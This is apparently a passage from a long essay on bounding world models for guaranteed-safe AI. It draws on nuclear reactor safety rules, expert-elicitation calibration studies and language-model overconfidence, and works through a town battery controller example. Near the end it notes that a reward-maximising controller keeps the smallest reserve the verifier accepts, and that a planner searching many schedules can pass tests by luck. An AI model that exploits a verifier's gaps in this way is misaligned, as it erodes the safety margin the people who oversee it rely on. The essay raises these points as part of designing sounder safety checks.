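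The factor of 1.2 is an example of how such margins build up. According to the NRC's *Decay Heat Changes to 50.46 and Appendix K*, it is the largest upward uncertainty in the draft standard for the first 10 million seconds (nearly four months) after shutdown. NRC staff later compared the prescribed heat with a detailed calculation for a typical fuel assembly.

| Time after shutdown | Appendix K heat (% of full power) | Detailed calculation | Excess |
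|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6.4 | 4.4 | 46% |
| 100 seconds | 4.3 | 3.0 | 43% |
| 1,000 seconds | 2.5 | 1.9 | 33% |
| 10,000 seconds | 1.3 | 1.0 | 35% |

The excess is well above 20%, partly because the prescribed calculation also assumes the reactor has been running forever. Each assumption is defensible, but no operating reactor fits all of them.

### What the margins cost

In 1988 the NRC amended the rule to allow a second way to comply. According to the final rule (Federal Register, 1988), research since 1974 had shown that the prescribed methods were highly conservative and that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than calculated.

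The margins limited how much power some plants could produce. The NRC estimated that a 5% power increase would save between $18 million and $127 million in replacement electricity, depending on the plant. Westinghouse reported that this accident limited most of its 47 operating plants.

One commenter objected that the change was illegal because it was based only on cost, and saw nothing wrong with large margins. The commission replied that safety factors should shrink as uncertainty decreases, and that unnecessary margins use resources that could improve safety elsewhere. It added that a large pipe break is so unlikely that the choice of method would have little effect on public risk.

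The amendment left Appendix K in place, so a plant that did not need more power could keep its old calculation indefinitely. A Commissioner had asked whether realistic calculations should have an explicit extra margin. The Commission decided against one because the required uncertainty analysis already included some conservatism.

Better measurement can shrink some margins without a new kind of model. The NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let plant owners assume less than 102% power if they could justify it. A plant that can measure its power to within 0.6% could then run about 1.4% higher without raising the power assumed in its analysis. If the instrument is good enough, measuring more accurately is the easiest way to tighten a bound.

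### How the realistic method works

A realistic calculation tries to predict what would happen and then adds an allowance for error. It usually runs as follows:

1. Engineers choose the accident and the quantity to limit, usually the highest cladding temperature.
2. A panel of experts lists the physical processes involved and ranks them by their effect on that quantity.
3. Engineers compare the computer program with experiments to estimate how far its treatment of each important process may be wrong. They express each error as a probability distribution.
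4. They run the program many times, drawing new random values from all the distributions each time.
5. They compare a high value among the results with 2,200 °F.

The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) recommends that a formula in the program match the average of the experimental data instead of putting a bound on it. If engineers leave a process out, they should include its possible effect in the uncertainty. The guide accepts a 95% probability of staying within the limits, mainly because engineers already used that level in similar work. It describes a fully rigorous mathematical treatment as "neither practical nor required".

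The 1989 guide's own recipe is to choose a shape for the distribution of temperatures and, if the shape is a bell curve, to add two standard deviations. Many nuclear engineers now use a result by the statistician Samuel Wilks that needs no assumption about the shape. Call the temperature that 95% of possible runs stay below $T_{95}$. A single random run has a 95% chance of staying below it, so the chance that at least one of 59 runs reaches it is

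$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.951.$$

The highest of 59 runs is an upper bound on 95% of outcomes, with 95% confidence. With 58 runs, the confidence is just under 95%. The method needs 59 runs whether the program has five uncertain inputs or fifty, whereas the work of splitting ranges multiplies with every added input. However, the method ignores the worst 5% of outcomes and needs a probability distribution for every input.

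Doing more runs usually gives a result closer to $T_{95}$ with the same guarantee. For example, engineers can use the third-highest of 124 runs instead of the highest of 59. But they have to fix the number of runs in advance. If they do three sets of 59 and report the lowest of the three maximums, the chance that the reported value falls below $T_{95}$ rises from about 5% to 14%.

The reactor's 5% chance of exceeding the limit applies only after a pipe has broken. If a large break happened once in 100,000 years of operation (an invented figure), the chance of exceeding the limit would be 1 in 2 million per year. The town's battery faces a peak every evening, so the 5% chance would apply every day, and 59 runs would be far too few.

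### Ranking the processes

The experts' ranking, which engineers call a phenomena identification and ranking table, determines how the 59 runs differ. Early in the accident, while water is rushing out, the peak temperature depends mainly on the fuel itself. Later, when the core refills, it depends more on the flow through the break, the behaviour of the pumps and how much emergency water arrives. A panel therefore ranks the processes separately for each phase. Some panels also grade how well researchers understand each process, and the important but poorly understood ones are the obvious candidates for new experiments.

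If the panel ranks an important process too low, engineers may hold it at a single value or leave it out. All 59 runs then share the error, so their agreement doesn't reveal it. Comparison with experiments can, unless a second error offsets the first. For example, a program might overestimate both the heat in the fuel and the cooling, and so predict the right temperature in a test rig but the wrong one in a reactor. Under the guide, engineers should check quantities other than temperature for this reason, and the NRC's review of Westinghouse's method has a chapter on such compensating errors.

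In 1988 the method was almost untried. The NRC's outside advisory committee and a second group of reviewers were generally favourable, but some reviewers doubted that anyone could demonstrate it for the whole accident. The commission went ahead, confident that its staff would finish the demonstration in time to review the first applications. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan notes that engineers have since extended the NRC's version, Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty, to many other reactor events.

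### Pessimistic for one quantity, optimistic for another

No single figure for the pressure in the containment, the strong building around the reactor, is conservative for both cooling and building-strength calculations. After a pipe break, steam has to leave the core before water can refill it. At higher pressure the steam is denser and escapes more easily, so the core cools sooner. Appendix K therefore caps the pressure that engineers may assume when they calculate cooling, and requires them to include every system that would reduce it. But engineers checking whether the building can withstand the accident have to assume a high pressure.

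Sometimes nobody knows in advance which assumption is worse. Appendix K requires engineers to assume that the coolant pumps have locked if that gives hotter cladding, and otherwise that they spin freely. Engineers must also try at least three values for the flow through the break. If the lowest gives the hottest cladding, they must try lower values until they find the peak temperature.

Pessimistic assumptions about one accident can also make another more likely to cause harm. Neutrons from the core gradually make the steel reactor vessel brittle, and a sudden rush of cold water could crack it. Fuel designers can protect the vessel by moving power away from the wall, but this makes the middle of the core run hotter, and the old calculation limited how much power they could move. The commission expected that the 1988 change could reduce the risk of such cracking.

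The same difficulty affects small leaks, which are more common than large breaks. The operators' response matters much more than errors in the calculation, so their instructions should describe the accident they will probably face. A calculation that uses the worst case for every assumption could lead them to expect the wrong events.

An interval model avoids part of this problem because it keeps the whole range, so the verifier can find the worst value for each quantity separately. For the town, high demand is the worst case for a blackout, but low demand may be the worst case for excessive voltage when the battery is selling. A range of 11 to 13 MW covers both dangers, whereas storing only 13 MW as a conservative estimate would miss the second.

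### What the margin was hiding

Appendix K's margins turned out to compensate for mistakes in its own rules. It listed a formula by Dougall and Rohsenow for how quickly steam and droplets cool a fuel rod, and later research showed that the formula overstates the cooling in some conditions. In 1988 the NRC barred new models from using it in those conditions, but let owners keep it in models that already had approval. The NRC justified this by the large margin in the calculation as a whole. It had established that margin by comparing the approved models with its own realistic programs, so it relied on predictive models for evidence that its bounding model was sound.

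The exemption ends if an owner changes a model in a way that lowers the calculated temperature by 50 °F (28 °C) or more.

By 2002 NRC staff had a list of effects that experiments had revealed since 1973 and that Appendix K did not address:

- Hot metal in the vessel can boil the incoming water, which leaves less weight of water to push it up into the core.
- Steam can sweep emergency water out through the break while the core is refilling.
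- Broken fuel can slump into places where the cladding has ballooned, which concentrates heat there.

All three effects make the accident worse. The same staff wanted to let owners use a more accurate figure for decay heat, which would have removed much of the known margin. They recommended that anyone who used it also model these effects and show that enough overall margin remained. As of August 2026, Appendix K still contains the factor of 1.2.

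This luck is useful, but a safety proof needs soundness, which requires each part of the model to contain the real behaviour. Here, an excess in one place made up for a gap in another, and nobody could know that the excess was large enough until researchers had found the gap and measured both.

The limits had a similar weakness. The 17% limit on cladding oxidation came from tests that compressed rings of oxidised cladding to see if they broke. Researchers calculated the rings' oxidation with the Baker-Just formula, which tends to overstate it. If an engineer switches to an accurate formula and keeps the 17% limit, the rule permits more real oxidation than the tests supported. A specification can therefore depend on errors in the model used to write it, and improving only the model may weaken the guarantee.

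Around 1980, researchers also found that cladding can absorb about six times as much hydrogen in ballooned regions where steam stands still. Rings from such cladding were brittle even below 17% oxidation. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits that reflected newly identified ways for cladding to become brittle. As of July 2026, the rule in force still has the 1974 limits. Ralph Meyer, who had presented the staff's findings on those limits in 2002, petitioned the NRC in 2022 to remove the temperature and oxidation limits.

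### Who made the judgments

Both routes depend on scientific judgment, but different people exercise it at different times.

| Judgment | Appendix K | Realistic method |
|---|---|---|
| How cautious to be | Commissioners, after a public hearing | NRC staff, following existing practice |
| Which processes to include | Commissioners, in a fixed list | An expert panel, for each method |
| How wrong each formula may be | Mostly the rule itself | The applicant's engineers, using test data |
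| Who checks | NRC staff, against the list | NRC staff, with their own programs and outside reviewers |
| How to change it | A new public rule | A new application |

Appendix K gathered the judgments into one public argument, and afterwards staff could largely check whether a model followed the list. The list was hard to change, however, because any change required another public process. The realistic route moved much of the work to the companies. The commission expected only three or four general models and estimated that reviewing each would take about one staff year. Its staff thought the best way to review a company's model was independent analysis with independent methods.

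Outsiders have found both routes hard to challenge. In 1988 an anonymous person in the industry complained that industry experts would be afraid to comment, and the commission dismissed the complaint for lack of supporting evidence. The NRC's *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature* rejects two petitions in which Mark Leyse used experiments on bundles of fuel rods to challenge parts of the rule.

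### What carries over to AI world models

The rules on errors would be easy to copy. Owners must report a change or error within 30 days if it moves the calculated temperature by more than 50 °F, and must report smaller ones every year. The rule covers errors in both directions because any large error casts doubt on the whole model. Errors are added regardless of sign, so +40 °F and −40 °F count as 80 °F. The commission admitted that the threshold was largely a matter of judgment. A town could require the same of its battery model, so that two mistakes in the demand forecast couldn't cancel out unnoticed.

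AI regulators could also copy the practice of keeping a second, independently built model to audit the first. Whoever approves a world model would then need staff who can build their own as well as review the applicant's.

The evidence is much harder to copy. The United States, Germany and Japan ran a joint test programme that included a full-scale copy of parts of a reactor vessel. Researchers also staged the accident itself, at a smaller scale, in a test reactor called LOFT. *Assessment of RELAP5/MOD 3.2 Using LOFT Large Break LOCA Test, LP-02-6* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 1998) simulated one of these tests to see how well a reactor program could predict it. Nobody can stage a city's response to an AI system in the same way, and people who know they are in a test may behave differently outside it.

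Reactor designs also change slowly. The NRC had 14 years of research between the two rules, and the plants changed little in that time. AI developers replace their models within months. Evidence about a world model of a power line or a chemical plant could still accumulate over decades, because the model describes the AI system's surroundings and not the system itself. A model of how people respond to a particular AI system would need new evidence for each version.

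Wilks's rule also needs care when an AI system searches for its own plans. Suppose a planner tries 1,000 trading schedules on the same 59 simulated evenings, and every schedule has a 5% chance of a blackout each evening. About 48 schedules will pass all 59 evenings by luck, and the planner will pick one of those, so the chosen schedule's clean record is worthless as evidence. Engineers can avoid this by testing that schedule on 59 evenings the planner has never used.

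## How often do the bounds set by experts and AI systems hold?

Reactor engineers could check many of their formulas against experiments. For other quantities there isn't enough data, so the modeller has to ask an expert for a range. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, say the NRC made the first attempt to standardise this questioning. It opened its procedure to scientific review in 1975 and found that its experts disagreed widely.

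Analysts check a set of ranges by measuring coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the range. If someone states many 90% ranges, about 90% of them should contain the true value, but measured coverage is usually well below that.

### Uncertainty in physics

A physicist can see how much readings scatter by repeating a measurement. But a systematic error, such as one from a badly calibrated instrument, shifts every reading the same way, so the physicist has to judge how large it might be. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. It should be easier than usual to state a good range for these constants, because they don't change and specialists measure them.

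*Not Normal* (2016) explains that physicists take a discovery seriously only if the result would be less likely without new physics than a draw more than five standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, a one-sided chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. This wide margin protects them only if the stated uncertainty is accurate. If the real standard deviation is twice the stated one, a result five stated deviations out is only 2.5 real ones out, and the chance rises to about 1 in 160.

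Alpert and Raiffa (2013), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, report experiments on how well people with no training in probability can give probability distributions for quantities they don't know. Pickhardt and Wallace (1974) found that untrained people's distributions were a doubtful guide to what actually happened, and that they had particular difficulty with the extremes, which are what safety bounds make claims about.

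### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-documented way of checking experts, known as structured expert judgment or the classical model. It works like this:

1. Analysts write test questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will.
2. For each question, and for the questions of real interest, every expert gives a median and the two ends of a 90% range.
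3. The analysts count how often the truth falls below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part or above it.
4. They calculate each expert's statistical accuracy, which is the probability that someone whose distributions were right would do at least this badly by luck.
5. They multiply this by a score for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges, and use the product to weight the experts in a combined distribution. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight.

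Colson and Cooke calculate that an expert whose 90% ranges are well calibrated has a 0.07 chance of three or more misses on ten questions, a 0.01 chance of four or more, and a 0.002 chance of five or more. Ten questions are a lenient test, because an expert whose ranges really miss 25% of the time still has a 78% chance of no more than three misses.

Most experts fail tests of statistical accuracy. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies done since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05, a score that only 5% would fall below if all of them were accurate. In an earlier set of 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that about a third of the experts scored below 0.0001, and that about a fifth of the studies had no accurate expert.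 An expert whose bounds hold often enough can still score badly if their medians are nearly always too high.

Almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, are no use for testing experts, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results don't predict performance in the expert's own field. A better question, from a study of food poisoning, was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Analysts can also ask experts to estimate figures that an agency will publish soon after the interviews.

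Experts' reputations are a poor substitute for testing their accuracy. Colson and Cooke report a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance. They also describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that used nine well-qualified experts. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about 1 in a billion, and only two experts received any weight.

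Cooke and colleagues tested whether such differences come from luck, or from some experts being tired on the day. For each of 49 studies, a computer dealt the experts' answers at random to imaginary experts, 1,000 times. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it was there in 20. Some people are better at judging what they don't know, although the analysis suggests that about a fifth of the panels may have had no lasting differences between their members.

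### One panel in detail

A pass or fail does not show how often the ranges held, but *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) gives the full results for one panel. In 2018, the panel's 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 test questions, giving 320 ranges that were each meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Between 54% and 60% of the ranges did, depending on how one counts values at the very edge. The best expert's ranges contained at least 14 of the 16 true values, and the worst expert's contained at most 4.

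The experts also tended to err in the same direction. On one question, 15 of the 20 gave ranges entirely above the true value, and on another, 15 gave ranges entirely below it. Nane and Cooke calculate that the choice of question accounts for 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, and the choice of expert for only 2%. Agreement among three of these experts would therefore have been weak evidence that they were right.

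Pooling helped a great deal, however. The simplest pool gives every expert equal weight and averages the probabilities they assign to each outcome. With Nane and Cooke's interpolation between the stated percentiles, the pool's 90% range contained the truth on all 16 questions, though on two of them the truth was barely inside it. On the questions that most of the panel missed, the few experts who had allowed for the right answer widened the pooled range enough to include it.

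The pool's ranges held 16 times in a row, which is a good record but a short one. Ranges that hold only 83% of the time would still have a 5% chance of doing this.

### How to combine several experts

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is a shortcut that can hide their disagreement. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution spread between 0 and 11, which reflects the disagreement.

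Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared the methods on the 49 studies. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges failed the 5% accuracy test in 28 studies, compared with 2 for the equal-weight pool of probabilities and 3 for the pool weighted by performance. Averaging the ends is common nonetheless, and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts of the pandemic, adopted it. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* argues that this method, which always gives a sharper forecast, can be better even where the average of the probabilities is already overconfident. Its data are forecasts of economic growth and inflation. For a safety bound, Cooke's results should count for more, because averaging the ends discards the disagreement between experts, which may be the only sign that the range is too narrow.

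It is less clear that safety engineers should use performance weights. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the pools on the rest. The weighted pool beat the equal-weight pool on the combined score for accuracy and informativeness in 42 of the 49 studies. But its advantage came from narrower ranges, and its average accuracy score was slightly lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. The weights therefore make the bound tighter but not more likely to be sound.

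The weights can also depend heavily on a few questions. For the ice-sheet panel, there are 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 questions for setting weights. Eight experts received weight under at least one choice, and seven of them received anywhere from none to all of the weight, depending on the choice. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* says that a true test on new cases is rarely possible, because studies of this kind usually ask about things that nobody can measure soon.

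With a bounding model, an engineer can be more cautious by keeping all 20 distributions in a credal set and requiring the policy to be safe under the worst of them. A single pessimist, well informed or not, is then enough to keep a danger in the model, so a badly informed one can make the bound loose.

Adding more experts to a panel does not reliably improve its estimates. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) studied 40 panels of at least ten members each, 698 experts in all. In larger panels the average member scored better on accuracy, but the panel's averaged best guess tended to have a larger error. Members who agreed most with the others about which ranges held were more accurate than their colleagues in panels that were accurate overall, but less accurate in inaccurate panels. An outsider who doesn't yet know whether a panel is accurate therefore can't use agreement to find out.

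### Ranges stated by language models

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help write world models, so it matters whether a language model can give a range that contains the true answer. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tests this with FermiEval, a set of order-of-magnitude questions from a school science competition. One question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models had to give the lowest and highest plausible powers of ten for each answer.

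The main test used three small commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model from xAI. On average, their 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time, and asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed this. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers also built ranges without using the ones the model stated. They had it answer with a single whole number, read off the probabilities it assigned to the 20 most likely first pieces of text, and built a range from the most probable numbers.

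| Confidence requested | Coverage of the stated range | Coverage from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The probabilities therefore reflected more uncertainty than the ranges the model gave when asked. The second method takes little compute, but its 99% ranges still miss ten times as often as they should. The other two companies' interfaces didn't reveal enough of the probabilities to try it.

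Epstein and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they call a perception tunnel. Each time it answers, the model behaves as if it had only a random slice of its full distribution. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, the stated ranges should cover about 59%, 62% and 64% of answers at the three levels. These figures match the table within the margin of error, which is about 4 percentage points either way for 500 questions. The table also fits a simpler explanation, that the model gives much the same range whatever percentage the prompt specifies.

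The difference matters because the tunnel theory implies a remedy. The remedy is to ask the same question many times, then take a very low value among the lower ends and a very high one among the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that if the slices fall at random positions, this recovers the model's full distribution, however small the slices are, but they did not test it. For a 99% range, the method needs the lowest 0.5% of the lower ends, so it takes at least a few hundred answers per question. If the model repeats one narrow range, asking again achieves nothing. Even when the method works, it recovers only the distribution the model would give if it used everything it had learned, which may still be wrong.

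Widening the stated ranges according to the models' past errors worked best. The researchers did this with conformal prediction, described earlier for the town's demand forecasts, using 500 questions with known answers. On 500 further questions, coverage came close to the requested level for all three models. The researchers also scored the ranges with a rule that adds the width to a penalty for misses. At 99%, missing by one power of ten raises the score as much as widening the range by 200 powers of ten. The widened ranges scored better at every level, and at 99% widening cut the average score by more than half.

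The conditions for this correction were good because the old and new questions came from the same collection, which made them alike in the way the method requires. The method does not guarantee that a model corrected on science-competition puzzles will give reliable ranges for the failure rate of a transformer. All three models are also small, and much more capable ones have appeared since, so the figure of 65% should not be taken as typical of language models in general. Even for newer models, the percentage attached to a range will probably mean little until someone has checked how often such ranges contain the true value.

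### From 90% to 1 in 10,000

Even a correct 90% range would fail on about 36 evenings a year, far more often than the town's ceiling allows. Nobody has tested experts on ranges that are meant to fail as rarely as that ceiling requires.

Engineers often fit a bell curve to an expert's range to estimate the chance of rarer outcomes. Suppose a grid expert gives 12 MW as the median for evening demand and 11.5 to 12.5 MW as a 90% range. The bell curve that fits these figures has a 1 in 10,000 chance of demand above 13.13 MW, so a reserve of about 6.3 MWh appears to meet the ceiling. Now suppose this expert's 90% ranges really hold 60% of the time, like those of the ice-sheet panel. The curve should then be nearly twice as wide, which raises the chance of demand above 13.13 MW to about 1 in 35 and moves the 1 in 10,000 level to 14.2 MW. That is more than the line and the battery can deliver together,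 so the corrected bound is too loose to show that any reserve meets the ceiling.

The calculation still assumes a bell curve, and experts' errors may not follow one. Cooke found that the average percentage error across 10,189 forecasts never stabilised, because occasional errors were so much larger than the earlier ones that they pulled the average up again. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. The 1 in 10,000 level is about 2.3 times as far from the centre as the 1 in 20 level on a bell curve, but 500 times as large on the fat-tailed curve that Cooke uses as an illustration.

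Widening a range by past errors works at ordinary confidence levels even when the errors have fat tails, because it uses the rank of the errors and not their average. But the 500 questions in FermiEval are just enough for a 99.8% range, and the town's ceiling requires 9,999 past errors.

People are also slow to learn from experience about probabilities this small, whereas weather forecasters learn every day whether it rained. If an engineer puts the chance of demand above 13 MW at 1 in 20,000 per evening and it is really 1 in 1,000, the town will still see such an evening only about once every three years, so a serious error may last through a whole job.

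Test questions are therefore most useful for the parts of a world model that come up often. An engineer could ask an expert how fast a battery module ages or how demand responds to a cold day, check the answers within a year, and model the rare event from these parts. The difficulty is then in combining the parts, because a cold evening when an ageing battery also fails is rare only if cold does not cause the failure. Colson and Cooke note that there may be no predictive expertise where an outcome depends heavily on how people behave.

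### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Besides ranges, a world model needs a list of the assumptions its proofs depend on, and AI systems may take on the job of writing it. Coverage can't measure whether that list is complete. Analysts can score a range once they learn the true value, but a missing assumption gives them nothing to score.

Engineers could still use the idea behind test questions by deleting several assumptions from a world model that experts have audited and counting how many an AI system restores. For the town's battery, they might remove the assumption that the line carries less on hot evenings, or the one that the charge gauge is accurate. The result would show how well the system finds the kinds of omission that engineers already know about. It would show much less about whether the system would find a risk that nobody involved had thought of, such as fire.

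Reviewers can also estimate how much they have missed, using the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 missing assumptions, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 4 of the second's 8, so the first probably found about half of all the missing assumptions. That puts the total at about 20. The two reviewers have found 14 between them, so about 6 are still missing. The estimate requires the reviewers to search independently, and they may not, since the ice-sheet experts mostly missed the same questions. Two copies of one language model are likely to be worse. Their lists would overlap heavily because they share the same blind spots, and the engineers would conclude that almost nothing remained to find.

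## Does setting a bound take less scientific judgment than making a prediction?

Somebody has to choose every range in a bounding model, whether an expert, a set of records or a language model suggests it. Supporters expect choosing ranges to take less scientific judgment than forecasting. One way to check is to list the decisions engineers would make for the town's battery controller under each approach.

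| Decision | To predict demand | To bound it | Effect of bounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | Choose which quantities affect blackouts | Choose the same quantities | Keeps it |
| Interactions | Write an equation for how heat changes demand and the line | Limit how far heat can lower the line's capacity | Makes it easier |
| Ranges | Give the likelihood of every level of demand | Give the lowest and highest levels | Removes most of it |
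| Extremes | Estimate the chance of 13.5 MW | Cap that chance, or rule 13.5 MW out | Keeps it |
| Dependence | Estimate how far neighbourhoods peak together | Allow every combination, or argue for fewer | Removes it while the bound stays useful |
| Acceptable risk | Choose a ceiling, such as 1 in 10,000 | Choose the same ceiling | Keeps it |
| Width | No such decision | Decide how much income to give up for a wider range | Adds it |

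Setting a bound saves the most scientific judgment in the middle of the range. A forecaster has to decide whether 11.8 MW is more likely than 12.1 MW, but an engineer setting a bound can ignore the question because a battery with 6 MWh in reserve can handle either equally well.

Setting a bound still requires judgment about extremes. Forecasters often make this judgment without noticing, because fitting a bell curve to ordinary cases also sets the probability of extreme ones. With a bounding model, an engineer has to choose that probability separately and defend the choice.

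### Why a bound may need less judgment

A bound is a weaker claim than a forecast. The exact distribution of demand is enough to calculate every true bound on it, but a bound is not enough to recover the distribution. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a world model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50. A safety proof first needs this claim to be accurate, which it can be without being exact.

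A bounding model also lets engineers who disagree keep all their theories. The first section gave two theories of demand, a plain bell curve and one with a cold snap on 1 evening in 2,000. To make a single forecast, the engineers would have to weight them. If they give the cold-snap theory 20%, the combined chance of demand above 13.5 MW is about 1 in 20,000, and a reserve of 7 MWh meets the ceiling. At any weight above 40%, it doesn't. Five years of records aren't enough to determine the weight. With a bounding model, the engineers need to agree only that one of the theories is right, though they still have to decide which theories are too far-fetched to include.

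Engineers who set a bound also know which direction is safe to err in. If they can't decide whether demand can reach 13.0 or 13.4 MW, they can choose 13.4. If the lower figure was right, the town holds back 0.8 MWh more than it needs to and loses £64 a day, at the earlier price of £80 per MWh, but it still has power. A forecaster aiming for accuracy has no safe direction. As the reactor rules showed, this advantage is limited, because a pessimistic value for one calculation can be an optimistic one for another.

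Finally, other people can check a bound more easily. Anyone who works on the town's grid can dispute the claim that demand never exceeds 13 MW. A single evening at 13.1 MW would refute it, but no single evening could refute the claim that demand follows a bell curve with an average of 12 MW and a standard deviation of 0.3 MW. Learned world models can be even harder to audit. Their operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds are often outside the model itself, according to a 2026 University of York article on world models.

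### Where judgment remains

None of this helps with choosing variables. An engineer who doesn't think of fires will leave them out of either kind of model.

It also doesn't help much with extremes. If the plain bell curve is right, the highest demand in five years of records would typically be about 13.0 MW. At 14 MW, the battery has nothing left to sell. Any useful upper limit lies between these figures, where the records contain few evenings or none, so the engineers have to choose it on other grounds, such as how many electric heaters people own, how much power each circuit can carry and what happened in colder towns.

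The people setting the bound also have to decide when to stop widening the range, and there is no formula for that. The choice depends partly on what the battery's spare energy is worth, so the bound reflects both scientific and financial judgment.

### How wrong the engineers can afford to be

How much judgment a bound takes depends on the policy it has to support. Let $\pi$ be a policy, such as always holding back 7 MWh, and let $c$ be the ceiling on risk. The policy meets the ceiling under some distributions and breaks it under others. The set of all those under which it meets the ceiling is

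$$W(\pi) = \{P : P(\text{harm under } \pi) \le c\}.$$

The policy is safe for the town if the true distribution $P^*$ is in $W(\pi)$. A proof in a bounding model shows that the model's credal set $C$ lies inside $W(\pi)$, and the engineers must then judge that $P^*$ lies in $C$. Since $W(\pi)$ is the largest set for which such a proof can succeed, they must at least judge that $P^*$ lies in $W(\pi)$. The policy's margin is how far $P^*$ can be from what the engineers expect before it falls outside $W(\pi)$.

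The same is true for a forecaster. A forecast can be wrong in many ways and still lead to a safe policy, as long as the truth is also in $W(\pi)$. But a verifier will accept a single forecast even if no one has asked how wrong it could be, while a bounding model can't run until somebody has given a range.

Judging directly that $P^*$ is in $W(\pi)$ would amount to judging that the policy is safe, so a model is useful only if its assumptions are easier to support with evidence than that judgment. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on Bengio and colleagues' harm bound, raises the question of whether anyone can enforce the boundary of a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to establish. An engineer who wrote "the evening shortfall never exceeds the reserve" into the town's model would get a proof immediately but learn nothing from it. "Demand never exceeds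 13 MW" is a better assumption because people can look for evidence about demand without knowing anything about the controller.

Engineers can calculate the margin for the battery. Suppose they expect the plain bell curve, with the same demand in both hours. The table shows how far each feature could differ from that forecast, with the others unchanged, before the chance of a blackout exceeds 1 in 10,000. In the last row, the town has a second identical battery.

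| Reserve | Daily income | Highest average demand | Largest standard deviation | Most frequent cold snaps (+1.5 MW) | Years without a cold snap needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 of 8 MWh | £140 | 12.009 MW | 0.302 MW | 1 evening in 77,000 | 633 |
| 7 of 8 MWh | £80 | 12.38 MW | 0.40 MW | 1 evening in 5,000 | 41 |
| 8 of 8 MWh | £0 | 12.88 MW | 0.54 MW | 1 evening in 480 | 4 |
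| 12 of 16 MWh | £320 | 14.88 MW | 1.08 MW | Every evening | None |

With a reserve of 6.25 MWh, the engineers would have to know the average to within 0.009 MW and the standard deviation to within 1%. Five years of records can't give them that precision, because the records leave an uncertainty of about 0.014 MW in the average and 0.01 MW in the standard deviation, even if the curve has the right shape and the evenings are independent. The engineers would also have to be sure that cold snaps come less than about once in 200 years. This is as hard as predicting the extremes of demand accurately.

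With 8 MWh, the average could be almost 0.9 MW higher than expected, and five years without a cold snap are enough to show that they are rare enough. Engineers could explain this to a town council in a few minutes. With 7 MWh, the average and the standard deviation are easy to judge, but the frequency of cold snaps is not. The engineers could look at old weather records, but they would have to assume that people still heat their homes in much the same way.

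A 6 MWh reserve has no margin here. It passed when the model limited demand to 13 MW, but the bell curve gives about a 1 in 2,300 chance that demand exceeds that limit. The earlier proof is valid only if the engineers have evidence that demand doesn't follow this curve, for example because circuit breakers cap it.

The town can therefore pay for a safety margin instead of finding out more about demand. It can give up trading income, or it can buy a second battery and no longer worry about cold snaps.

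A controller trained to earn as much as possible will keep the smallest reserve that the verifier accepts, whereas a human operator might keep a little extra out of habit. If the model's upper limit is 13.5 MW, the controller will hold back exactly 7 MWh, so the town's only protection against unexpectedly high evening demand is whatever caution the engineers built into the limit.

Engineers can also calculate a margin for each assumption. Suppose the model's limit on demand is 13 MW and the town requires a reserve of 7 MWh, which is 1 MWh more than the proof needs. The policy then remains safe in any one of these cases:

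- the line carries 9.5 MW instead of 10;
- the peak lasts 2 hours 20 minutes instead of 2 hours;
- the charge gauge reads 1 MWh too high.

All three use the same spare 1 MWh, so the town can't rely on them together. But the engineers can use the list to decide what to check. They would probably notice a gauge that was wrong by an eighth of the battery's capacity, but the line could easily lose 5% of its capacity on a hot evening.

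### Narrowing the range until the proof succeeds

When a proof fails, the verifier can usually show which case caused the failure, such as an evening with 13.4 MW in both hours. The engineers can then change the policy or argue that such an evening can't happen. Sometimes they will be right, and the refinement methods described earlier work by removing such false alarms. But because only a failed proof gives the engineers a reason to examine the range again, they will tend to find the mistakes that made it too wide and miss those that made it too narrow.

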